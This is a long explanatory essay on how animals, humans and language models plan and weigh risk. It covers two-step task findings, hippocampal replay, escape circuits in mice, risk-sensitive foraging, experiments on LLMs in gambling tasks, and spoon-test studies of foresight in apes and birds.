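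Drummond and Niv report that stress and a distracting memory task both make people's choices less model-based. Young children mostly show the model-free pattern, and the model-based pattern appears in adolescence and strengthens into adulthood.

But a low model-based weight doesn't show that someone can't plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* used simulations to show that looking ahead doesn't improve accuracy on the original version of the task, so a player who can plan may not bother to.

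### A version for rats

In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) adapted the task for rats, which can produce many trials of planned behaviour in one session. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes the procedure, in which a rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice makes the left reward port available 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent of the time, and the other choice reverses these probabilities. At any moment, one reward port gives water with a probability of 80 per cent and the other with a probability of 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

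The rats' choices mainly followed the model-based pattern. Miller and colleagues then used the drug muscimol to silence either the dorsal hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, or the orbitofrontal cortex. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, both treatments reduced the model-based influence on choice, which shows that these regions contribute to the behaviour rather than merely being active during it.

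However, a brain region can contribute to planning without simulating the future. The later work on orbitofrontal cortex concluded that the values represented there help the rat learn from outcomes but do not drive its choices. The role of the hippocampus is also puzzling, because rats with damage to hippocampal structures have still passed devaluation tests. The two-step task and the devaluation test evidently don't measure exactly the same ability, although researchers use both to test goal-directed behaviour.

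Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan argued in 2015 that a well-practised animal could produce the model-based pattern by habit. After many sessions, a rat might have learned a few fixed links between the last outcome and the next choice: port A after water on the left, port B after no water on the left, and the reverse for the right. The last outcome would then be part of the stimulus, and the rat could show all four model-based tendencies in the table above without predicting where its choice will lead.

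One way to rule this out is to also change the links between first choices and later states over time, as in the mouse task in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A fixed rule fails whenever those links reverse, whereas a model-based animal can update its model and carry on. Researchers can also look in the brain for signs that an animal represents a place before it goes there.

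### Neural signs of looking ahead

In the 1930s, psychologists noticed that a rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks back and forth before it moves. They called this vicarious trial and error, a name that implied the rat was thinking about the future (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*). Rats pause like this early in learning, do it less as a route becomes familiar, and may start again when the experimenter changes the task. This pattern fits the idea that rats deliberate until a habit takes over.

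The behaviour has other possible explanations. Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012), in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, note that psychologists first regarded the pausing as exploration, and that later theories connected it with resolving conflict. A rat that turns its head from side to side may be gathering information or may be drawn equally in both directions, and an observer can't tell which from the movements alone.

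Recordings from the hippocampus provide better evidence. Each of its place cells fires when a rat is in a particular location, so researchers can tell from their activity which location the brain is representing. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when a rat paused at a choice point, the represented location moved ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other. The cells represented places ahead of the rat more than places behind it, so their activity wasn't just a record of where the rat had been.

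In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded place cells in rats in an open arena, with no corridors to limit their route. Just before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in brief sequences that tended to trace a path from its current position to that goal. The sequences also predicted where the rat would go next, even when it had not travelled between those two points before.

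These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that a rat only responds to what is in front of it, but they do not show how it chooses. A sequence that leads to the goal might help the rat decide where to go, or it might result from a decision the rat has already made. A plan also requires some estimate of what reaching each place is worth, and the decoded activity indicates only the places.

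Such activity may be more routine than the word "deliberation" suggests. Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* describes work at the University of California, San Francisco, in which hippocampal activity represented the left and right paths on alternate cycles of the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity in the hippocampus. The alternation was not perfect, but its close link to the rhythm suggests that the hippocampus may generate possible paths routinely. Some other process would then have to select among them.

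Silencing part of the brain with the drug muscimol is a more direct test. In *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, muscimol in the dorsal hippocampus changed how rats paused at choice points when they had to learn a new rule, but it had no such effect in the ventral hippocampus. Together with the two-step results, this makes it likely that the dorsal hippocampus has some role in producing flexible choices.

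Hippocampal sequences also occur when an animal is resting or asleep and has no choice to make. Researchers call this replay, and it could serve a different purpose. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* discusses the possibility that a model-based system trains the model-free one by giving it examples. The brain would use its map during rest to update the stored values, and the animal would later act on those values without looking ahead. An observer who recorded only the moment of choice would find a habit and miss the planning that had shaped it.

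### Methods that fit neither description

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between the two methods. For each state or action, a system stores how often it can expect to visit each later state, usually counting distant visits for less. It stores the rewards of those states separately and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

Q(state, action) = Σ expected future visits to each state × reward of that state

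In the lever example, the system stores that A leads to food once and never to water. When the food's worth falls from 10 to 0, the value of A becomes 1 × 0 = 0, and the system switches to B at once, just as a model-based system does. But it does this by looking up a forecast it made earlier, without tracing a path through the task.

A model-based system and one with a basic successor representation behave differently when the route changes. Suppose lever A opens a left-hand tunnel to food and lever B a right-hand tunnel to water, and the food is good again. An experimenter swaps the far ends of the tunnels and lets the animal explore them without touching the levers. A model-based system can combine its old knowledge that B opens the right tunnel with its new knowledge that this tunnel leads to food, and so it presses B. A system with a basic successor representation still predicts that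 A leads to food, and it presses A until further experience or replay corrects the prediction.

An animal could therefore pass the standard devaluation test without looking ahead step by step. Its behaviour would still count as goal-directed by Dickinson's definition, because the animal would represent the outcome of its act and use that outcome's current value. The test is evidence of what controls an act, but it doesn't settle how much computation happens just before the act.

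A chess player can mix the methods in another way, by looking a few moves ahead and then judging the resulting positions by experience instead of following every line to checkmate. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a model that similarly uses stored values for the branches it does not explore. But Drummond and Niv point out that a player who dismisses every line that begins badly will never find the queen sacrifice that wins the game. They also mention that an animal with very little experience of a task might recall one past episode that went well and repeat it, which involves neither a full map nor a reliable stored value.

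The evidence about dopamine also fits a pure model-free account less neatly than it once did. *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans* describes work in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in rats and the rats learned to associate one cue with another. The cues did not gain stored value of their own, although a pure model-free account predicts that they would.

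### Doubts about the human data

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged the standard reading of the two-step task in 2020. When they gave people more detailed instructions, the choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. They also showed that a purely model-based learner that misunderstands the task can appear to use both kinds of learning, and found that many participants did misunderstand it.

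For example, someone who wrongly believes that the first choice affects the chance of winning will repeat it after a win on the unusual screen. This behaviour would count as model-free under the table above, but the person is reasoning from an incorrect model. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) notes more generally that participants may not represent a task the way the experimenter does.

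Even when people understand the task correctly, small changes to its design alter the expected pattern. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* considers a version in which every final option pays out 80 per cent of the time. A model-based learner is then less likely to repeat a choice after reaching the usual screen than after the unusual one, in addition to the effect of reward shown in the table. A researcher who compared the results with the original pattern could easily misread them.

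The same year, Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued more broadly that researchers had been too confident in treating two algorithms as two processes in the mind, and that this habit had narrowed their research questions. Learning and choosing depend on many components, such as how an animal divides the world into states and what it can hold in memory. A change in any of these could make behaviour look more or less model-based.

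Drummond and Niv accept that the division into two is simple, but they reply that mixed behaviour doesn't rule out separate algorithms, because two systems could cooperate on almost every choice. They can also point to the lesion experiments, in which damage to one circuit removed habits and damage to another removed sensitivity to the outcome.

Both sides have a point, because they are largely talking about different things. Model-free and model-based control are different kinds of calculation, as the lever example shows. Rats have two partly separate circuits, but the claim that each circuit runs a different one of the two textbook algorithms is poorly supported, especially in people.

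The method is easier to establish for machines, at least when a programmer has written it explicitly, but knowing it doesn't settle what to call the behaviour. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a discussion among AI safety researchers, repeats an example of two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches through the possible continuations, while the other looks up its move in an enormous table. The search program seems more goal-directed, and would probably cope better if the rules changed. A participant replies that powerful model-free game-playing systems also seem fairly goal-directed, and that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. The two opinions are compatible if one concerns how a program computes its moves and the other how reliably it reaches an outcome.

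### Reaction as deliberation with one candidate

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a single framework for reacting and deliberating. In it, a system makes a decision by proposing one or more candidates, promoting some over others by some criterion, and acting on the result. A rat at a fork might propose "left" and "right", promote "left" because it expects food there, and turn left.

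In this scheme, a reaction is the limiting case in which the system proposes only one candidate. There is no other candidate to compare it with, so the promoting step changes nothing and the proposal leads straight to the act. Sourbut accepts the odd consequence that a rock counts as a reactive system that always proposes doing what a rock would do.

The scheme is useful because it separates two ways a decision can go wrong. A system may rank its candidates well but never come up with a good one, or it may come up with a good one and rank it too low. Sourbut thinks that people who discuss planning focus too much on ranking. In this scheme, one decision can also set up another, as when a person decides to cross a room and more automatic processes then place each foot. The scheme also raises the question of where a reaction came from, since the comparison may have happened long before the act,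 during evolution or past learning.

Sourbut's distinction differs from the one between model-free and model-based control, because whether a system compares several candidates is separate from whether it uses a model. The model-free system in the lever example compares the stored values of A and B, 10 and 4, before it acts. In Sourbut's terms that is a proper deliberation, even though the system predicts nothing about food or water. A system might also use a model to work out where a single route leads, and take that route without considering another.

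Sourbut calls the analysis speculative and says it feels somewhat vacuous. He built it by looking for features common to very different cases, including animals, plants, natural selection and bureaucracies, and he claims no special knowledge of the algorithms they use. Almost anything fits the scheme once reactions count as a limiting case, so fitting it is not evidence that a system deliberates. Showing that a system deliberates requires finding the separate candidates and showing that changing how the system ranks them changes what it does.

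## How animals, humans and language models weigh risk

A mouse that sees a shadow growing overhead has very little time to choose between running, freezing and continuing to eat, and each choice can turn out well or badly. Continuing to eat gets it another mouthful if the shadow comes from a cloud, but could get it killed if the shadow comes from a hawk. To weigh a risk in the full sense, an animal has to consider how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. Many animals change their behaviour sensibly as risks change, but a simpler process could explain much of this.

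### Danger near and far

In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that an animal's defences depend on how imminent it perceives an attack to be. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* describes their scale, which starts at complete safety and ends with the predator about to eat its prey. A rat that leaves its shelter to look for food is at some risk even if it has detected no predator. It typically freezes when it notices one, and bursts into vigorous activity if the predator touches it. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* explains that the rat's response depends on its estimate of how soon the predator could reach it, as well as on the distance. According to *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework*, different but interacting brain circuits control the defences at each stage.

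In *When Fear Is Near* (2007), Mobbs, Petrovic and colleagues looked for a similar shift in people. Fourteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner and steered a triangle through a maze while a computer-controlled predator chased it. If caught, they received one electric shock in some chases and three in others. While the predator was far away, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people compare the value of different options. As the predator closed in, activity rose in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that controls fast defences such as freezing and flight. This region also responded more strongly when the volunteers expected three shocks.

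The result fits the idea that fixed defences replace slow evaluation as danger approaches, and it shows that both can occur in one person during a single chase. But a scan can show where brain activity changes without showing what the region is computing. Mobbs and colleagues suggested that the prefrontal activity might reflect a comparison of escape strategies, and they also considered other explanations. Volunteers still had to steer around corners when the predator was close behind, so they had not necessarily stopped planning. Planning may have become worse, since *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes a follow-up in which people made more movement errors when harm was imminent.

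### When to run

Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill argued in 1986 that prey may delay fleeing after they detect a predator. Biologists had tended to assume that prey flee immediately. In Ydenberg and Dill's model, an animal that flees early loses food or a chance to mate, and one that stays risks capture. The risk of staying grows as the predator approaches, and the animal should leave when that risk equals the loss from fleeing.

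Suppose that an animal loses 10 units by leaving a patch of food, and that the danger of staying, in the same units, is 100 divided by the predator's distance in metres. The two are equal when the predator is 10 metres away, so the animal should run then. If the food is twice as valuable, it should wait until the predator is 5 metres away. If the predator is twice as dangerous, it should leave at 20 metres. In later models, which Cooper (2015) discusses, the animal chooses the best distance instead of the one at which the loss and the danger are equal, but the trade-off is the same.

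Blumstein (2016) describes the evidence for such a trade-off as overwhelming. Most of it comes from measuring how close a threat, often a walking person, can get before an animal flees. Lagos, Ebensperger and Herberstein (2014), in *A quantitative test of the 'economic' and 'optimal' models of escape behaviour*, pointed out that this support was largely qualitative. Many studies had shown that flight distance changed in the expected direction, but no one had measured what an animal loses by fleeing.

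Dill and Ydenberg (1987), in *The group size – flight distance relationship in water striders*, tested the idea on insects no more than two days old. Water striders live on the surface of ponds, and hungry adults sometimes eat the young. The researchers let young striders feed on a dead fly while an adult approached. Each insect in a bigger group is less likely to be the victim, so it should let the adult come closer before it gives up its meal. Flight distance fell as groups grew from two to five, but lone striders fled later than pairs. Dill and Ydenberg attributed this to a single insect being slower to notice the adult.

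Dill and Ydenberg wrote that an animal "weighs" the disadvantages of fleeing against those of remaining. This need not describe anything that happens inside a two-day-old insect. Over many generations, natural selection could favour striders that wait longer to flee when they have more neighbours. The advantages and disadvantages would then explain why the insect follows this rule, even though the insect doesn't represent them.

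### How a mouse brain sets the threshold

Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, studied how the mouse brain decides whether to flee. Mice were more likely to flee, and fled more vigorously, when a threat was more intense. Their behaviour fit a simple model well, in which a mouse flees if the level of threat exceeds a threshold.

Evans and colleagues found a circuit that could do this. Cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes, became more active as the threat became more intense. These cells send signals to cells in the periaqueductal gray, which became active only when the mouse fled. The connections between the two groups are weak and unreliable, so usually only strong, sustained activity gets through and makes the mouse run. The researchers also manipulated the circuit with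 light and concluded that the connection is necessary for escape.

Other parts of the brain can make this response more or less likely. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, researchers showed mice a faint expanding spot that resembled a predator approaching from above. The mice escaped on about 37 per cent of trials, and on about 82 per cent after a drug suppressed a group of inhibitory neurons in the visual system. Mice can also learn not to run if they repeatedly meet such a threat without being harmed.

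A mouse's flight is a decision in the sense that its brain sorts situations into those that call for flight and those that do not, but the mouse doesn't have to represent what will happen if it stays. Choosing where to run may require more knowledge. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) reports that animals head for shelters they know about, quickly change their route when they find a new shelter, and mostly freeze when they know none is within reach. A single escape can therefore begin when a signal crosses a threshold and then follow a route that depends on memory.

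### Gambling for enough food

Food can be uncertain too, and sometimes an animal should prefer a gamble. Imagine a small bird that needs 100 units of energy by dusk to survive the night. It can use a steady feeding place or a variable one, and both give the same amount on average. If its total for the day follows a bell curve, its chance of reaching 100 depends on the average and on the spread, which is the standard deviation:

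P(survive) = P(Z > (100 − average) / spread)

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Average intake by dusk | Steady place (spread 5) | Variable place (spread 20) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

Under what behavioural ecologists call the energy-budget rule, a bird should gamble if an average day's food would not keep it alive, and avoid the gamble if it would starve only on a bad day.

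Thomas Caraco and colleagues provided the first evidence for it in 1980, in experiments with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American birds. One feeder always gave the same number of seeds, and the other gave a varying number with the same average. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts, juncos on a high energy budget preferred the steady feeder, while those on a low budget preferred the variable feeder.

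Later results were much less consistent. In 2013, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed three decades of research and found that most studies did not show the predicted shift, even though journals probably favoured positive results. Failures to find the shift also became more common over time. They argued that researchers should never have expected the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because its predictions assume that the animals already know the odds. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* (2018) also describes support for the rule as weak.

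Part of the trouble may be that researchers applied the rule too crudely. At an average of 20 units, the bird in the example would almost certainly die at either feeding place, and at 180 it would almost certainly live. The choice matters only between these extremes, and *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a newer version of the rule that accounts for this. Other findings are harder to reconcile with the rule. Bateson (2002) notes that an animal's attitude to risk can depend on what kind of quantity varies and even on the number of feeding options. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when the journey between patches was short and had no preference when it was long. The rule predicts a shift in this direction, but the rats did not come to prefer the variable patches.

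### Getting the same choices from a simpler rule

Even if every junco had followed the energy-budget rule, this would not show that juncos estimate their chances of surviving the night. A bird might have an inborn tendency to visit the variable feeder when hungry and the steady one when full. The bird with an average of 90 would usually be hungry and the bird with an average of 110 usually full, so each would make the better choice in the table without any information about dusk, the 100 units or the odds.

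Hunger can change risk-taking in simple ways. Crayfish make fewer escape movements after going without food, according to a review by Evans and colleagues. In young zebrafish, hunger increases the activity of certain serotonin neurons, which recruit visual cells that respond to small objects. The fish then treats more of what it sees as possible food, which may be why it approaches things that a well-fed fish would avoid. If so, it takes more risks without calculating whether they are worth taking.

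Learning from reward can also produce a preference about risk by accident. Suppose one feeder always gives 4 seeds and another gives 0 or 8 with equal chances. A model-free animal starts with a stored value of 4 for each feeder and a learning rate of 0.5. If it tries the variable feeder and gets nothing, that feeder's stored value falls to 2. If it always chooses the feeder with the higher value, it never returns to learn that the two are equally good on average. An observer would call the animal cautious, though it has stored nothing about how much the seeds vary.

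Risk preference also depends on what varies. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes birds that preferred a variable wait for water, averaging 15 seconds, to a fixed one. A learner would show the same preference if quick rewards strengthened its choice much more than slow ones weakened it.

Experimenters can test whether an animal really evaluates its options by separating features that usually go together. For example, they could keep two birds equally hungry but teach one that a longer night is coming. If that bird adjusted its choices, hunger alone could not explain the change. They could also present new combinations of amounts and odds and see whether the animal's earlier choices predict its response.

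### What a gamble is worth to a monkey

William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz took the second approach in 2014. They offered two monkeys a choice between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. They varied the guaranteed amount until each monkey chose it as often as the gamble. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent and use it to calculate a utility function, which describes how much each amount is worth to the person or animal.

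To see how this works, set the utility of no juice at 0 and of 1 millilitre at 1. Suppose a monkey treats an even gamble between the two as equal to 0.6 millilitres for certain. Then:

utility(0.6) = ½ × utility(0) + ½ × utility(1) = 0.5

The monkey gives up the gamble only for more than its average of 0.5 millilitres, so it is risk-seeking here. The experimenter can next offer a gamble between 0.6 and 1 millilitres to find the amount with a utility of 0.75, and continue in this way until the whole utility curve is clear.

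Both monkeys sought risk when the amounts of juice were small and avoided it when they were larger. Their utility curves also predicted the certainty equivalents of gambles that the researchers had not used to construct the curves. A rule such as "gamble when thirsty" would not predict these. The monkeys' dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to the same extra amount of juice where the utility curve was steeper.

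This is much better evidence of evaluation than the junco results. It suggests that a monkey consistently combines amounts and odds into something like a single value. It doesn't show that the monkey considers the possible outcomes one by one. The monkeys had a lot of practice with the cues, and dopamine responses like these could train a model-free system to store the value of a gamble.

### Turning down a test

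An animal can also face uncertainty about what it knows. Robert Hampton tested this in rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials, after the wait but before the test appeared, the monkey could decline the test and receive a less attractive food for certain.

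If the monkeys could tell how well they remembered the picture, they should decline the test when their memory was poor, and so be more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they could not refuse. Hampton found that they were. On occasional trials he showed no picture, and the monkeys declined far more often.

Hampton's monkeys had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so those pictures could not have prompted the choice. In earlier experiments, by contrast, animals could decline a hard perceptual task while the stimulus was present, so they might simply have learned to avoid stimuli that often led to failure, such as a medium tone.

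An associative explanation is still possible, because a weak memory can itself act as a stimulus. If monkeys usually failed when the memory was faint, they could learn to link faintness with declining the test, just as they might link a light with a lever. Mike Le Pelley showed in 2012 that simple reinforcement learning could reproduce several results that other researchers had taken as signs that animals monitor their own uncertainty. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the state of the monkey's own memory the cue. Using that cue to avoid a bad bet is a useful form of risk control, even if the monkey has no thought about being unsure.

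### Dangers people have only heard about

Juncos, rats and monkeys learn about a gamble mostly by taking it. People can also act on a description. Someone who has never had a shock or lost a house can refuse to touch a wire after reading a warning sign, or buy insurance against a fire. People can compare odds they have never experienced, and a sentence can change their estimate immediately. This ability goes beyond adjusting to past rewards, though a person who avoids a wire at the sight of a familiar warning sign may also be acting from habit.

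People choose differently when they read a gamble's odds than when they learn them from experience. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students a series of gambles. Half the students read the amounts and probabilities. The other half pressed buttons to see as many sample results as they liked, then chose once for real. In one problem, the options were 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. The gamble was chosen by 36 per cent of the students who read the odds, compared with 88 per cent of those who sampled the results.

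When the gamble was a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, the difference went the other way, with 48 per cent of people taking it after reading a description and 20 per cent after learning about it from experience. Both gambles were worth 3.2 points on average, but the rare result was a loss of the expected points in the first and a large win in the second. People who read about the rare result gave it more weight than people who had to discover it.

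One reason is that students typically drew only about 15 samples, or around seven from each option. The chance of missing a 10 per cent result in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so nearly half of these students would never have seen the 32 points. Their choices could be sensible given what they had seen, so comparing an animal that has sampled a gamble with a person who has read its exact odds could be misleading.

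### Language models as gamblers

The difference between description and experience is less clear for a language model, because it usually receives even its past results as text. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek with 360 people, 120 on each of three standard tasks. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

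In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less but make money overall. All five models chose the profitable decks more often than people did. However, each prompt listed the model's previous choices and their results, while people saw one result at a time and had to remember the earlier ones.

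In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds. They see ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin, and bet between 5 and 95 per cent of their current score on the colour of that box. The models almost always chose the more common colour. People bet about a quarter of their score when the split was six to four, and much more as the odds improved. The models adjusted their bets far less. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 per cent whatever the odds, and achieved the highest total scores.

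The largest bet always gives the highest average score, although this behaviour looks like indifference to risk. At six to four, betting 95 per cent increases the expected score by 0.95 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 19 per cent, while betting 25 per cent increases it by only 5 per cent. The large bet is also much riskier. If a player starts with 100 points and wins six of ten bets, betting 25 per cent each time leaves about 121 points, while betting 95 per cent leaves almost nothing. People's caution is therefore reasonable if they care about a typical result.

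A model that bets the maximum every time could be calculating which bet has the highest expected score, or following a fixed tendency to bet big on the favourite. Both explanations predict the same choices, as the two explanations of the juncos did. GPT-4o is harder to describe as a maximiser, because it mostly bet less than half its score and adjusted its bets only slightly to the odds. Li and colleagues reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs to reduce the chance that models were repeating answers from their training data. They also varied the prompts for GPT-4o and found the same general pattern.

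In the remaining task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Four of the five models sorted more cards correctly than people did. But when those four made mistakes, they were more often still using the old rule than guessing at random, while people were more often guessing.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a model's internal workings as well as its choices. They used the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after a loss they have settled. They collected 54,450 responses from 25 models to stories about paper and settled gains and losses. In each response, the model chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and rated the risk. The models' answers changed with the story, but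 not in the human pattern. For example, larger settled losses led to larger bets.

The researchers then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose internal activity they could record and change. They compared its activity on 756 matched pairs of stories, in which one story had a settled result and the other did not, and calculated the average difference in activity. This difference identified the settled story in 91 per cent of new pairs. It worked for both gains and losses.

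To test whether the model used this information when it bet, Walsh and Barkett added the difference to the model's activity or subtracted it while the model answered 648 prompts. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength. The average bet rose slightly whether they pushed the activity towards "settled" or towards "on paper", although the two would be expected to have opposite effects if this information controlled the choice.

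The experiment follows a similar standard to that of the mouse work, in which researchers recorded activity that tracked a threat and then changed the circuit to see whether escape changed. But its negative result is weak evidence. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether a result was settled or on paper, the same kind of intervention raised its "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. An intervention that barely changes the model's answers to that question can't show much about whether the information affects its bets.

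## Whether animals plan for needs they do not yet have

A hungry junco that chooses the variable feeder may do so only because it is hungry at that moment. Hunger can't explain why a bird that has just eaten would prepare for the next morning. Such preparation would be good evidence of planning if neither instinct nor past reward accounted for it.

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, as described in *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025), only humans can anticipate a future event and act on it when the event involves a need they don't have at present. A squirrel that buries nuts in its first autumn has never known a winter, and evolution can account for the burying, so this behaviour is not a counterexample.

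The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis defended the hypothesis as part of a broader view about mental time travel, the ability to relive one's own past and imagine oneself in possible futures. Cases of brain damage suggest that remembering the past and imagining the future are connected. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, who lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He can still play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds and can't imagine his future.

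Jays cannot tell us what they remember or imagine. Collaro, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel*, argue that remembering an event does not require mental time travel, and that researchers should pay careful attention to the behaviour a memory makes possible. Similarly, the experiments on planning test whether an animal prepares for a particular future, and leave open whether it experiences anything as it does so.

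### The spoon test in apes

The psychologist Endel Tulving took his test of foresight from an Estonian tale. A girl dreams of a pudding that she can't eat because she has no spoon, so the next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. To pass the "spoon test", an animal has to collect a tool in one place for use later in another. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, the test must ensure that the animal isn't acting on a desire it has now and that nothing in view prompts the right choice.

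Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave apes a version of the test in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They first trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get fruit from an apparatus with a tool, as Scientific American reported. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape went to a waiting room while someone cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later it could return, but it could get the fruit only if it brought back the right tool. The apes did this more often than expected by chance, even when the wait lasted 14 hours, and they did not need to see the apparatus while they chose.

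Mulcahy and Call ran a control to check whether the apes carried the tool simply because they had come to like it. An ape that brought the tool back received food but had nothing to use the tool on. If reward alone explained the carrying, these apes should have learned to carry the tool too. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of the four never brought the tool back and the other two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the main experiments had carried their tools in order to use them.

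### Jays that store food for breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues published the best-known experiment on birds in 2007, using western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that eight jays spent nights in two rooms and found breakfast in only one of them. In this phase they had only powdered food, which they could not hide, so no jay could learn that storing food in the room without breakfast was useful.

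One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays whole food items they could store. The birds had already eaten, but they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In another experiment, which Zentall describes, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. They tended to store each food in the room where they didn't get it for breakfast.

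The experimenters tested the jays before any of them had benefited from the right choice, so reward for that choice can't explain the result. But jays specialise in storing food. They may have an inborn tendency to store it wherever they have gone hungry, or to spread each kind around, and may show no foresight about anything else.

In later experiments, jays first ate their fill of one food. If they considered only their current appetite, they should then have preferred to hide a different food. Davies and Clayton report that both scrub-jays and Eurasian jays instead appear to store the food they will want later, which counts directly against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

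The evidence from other species is mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the scrub-jay breakfast result did not replicate in Canada jays, which belong to the same family. Squirrel monkeys passed a test of preparing for a future need, while rats and rhesus monkeys appeared to fail. Davies and Clayton add that some of the results have failed to replicate, and that critics doubt whether such tests show human-like foresight. Different results in other species don't refute the scrub-jay result, but eight birds are a small basis for a general claim.

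### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Suddendorf and Corballis wanted evidence from tasks for which a species has no special adaptation, and from an animal's first attempt, before it can learn from the result. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tried to provide both in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. Wild ravens do not habitually use tools, and no one has seen them barter.

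Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In one task, they learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it. In the other, they learned over 35 trials to trade a bottle cap for food. They also handled other objects and found them useless. Later, in a different place, each raven could pick one object from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trading partner became available only after a delay. In two of the experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once.

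| Experiment | Delay | Food on the tray | Stone chosen | Bottle cap chosen |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| 4 | None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

When the tray held food but no useful object, the ravens always took the food, so in the third experiment they were giving up something they wanted. They chose the useful object on all eight first trials (one for each bird in each task) and later used it on six of them.

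Kabadayi and Osvath considered the difference between the last two experiments important. They argued that if a stone had a fixed appeal for the ravens, the delay should have made no difference. In their view, the birds chose it more often in the fourth experiment because the reward was closer. But the ravens in that experiment walked past the box or the trading partner on the way to the tray, which could have freshly reminded them of it.

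### How an object can become valuable

In a 2017 reply, Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf asked whether the ravens' behaviour had a simpler explanation. Before the test, the stone and the bottle cap had led to food and the other objects had not. A raven might therefore take the stone because the object has become attractive, without thinking of the box. If so, success on the first trials is weak evidence of planning, because the ravens had already learned its value in training.

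An experiment by Dickerson, Ainge and Seed in 2018 showed that children can pass an ordinary spoon test without foresight. As *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes it, children saw a particular problem and then chose between two objects they valued highly, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. If the other object had been worthless, they could have passed by taking the one they valued. Kabadayi and Osvath had noted that their ravens did better than four-year-olds in a comparable task, but that comparison means little if a subject can pass without foresight.

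Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, dispute the objection that apes just take whatever has earned them the most food. They discuss an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees had earned food many times by handing a token to a person, but failed to collect the token when the exchange came an hour after the choice. If the objection were right, the chimpanzees should have collected it. Suddendorf and Corballis concluded from the same failure that the foresight of great apes is surprisingly poor.

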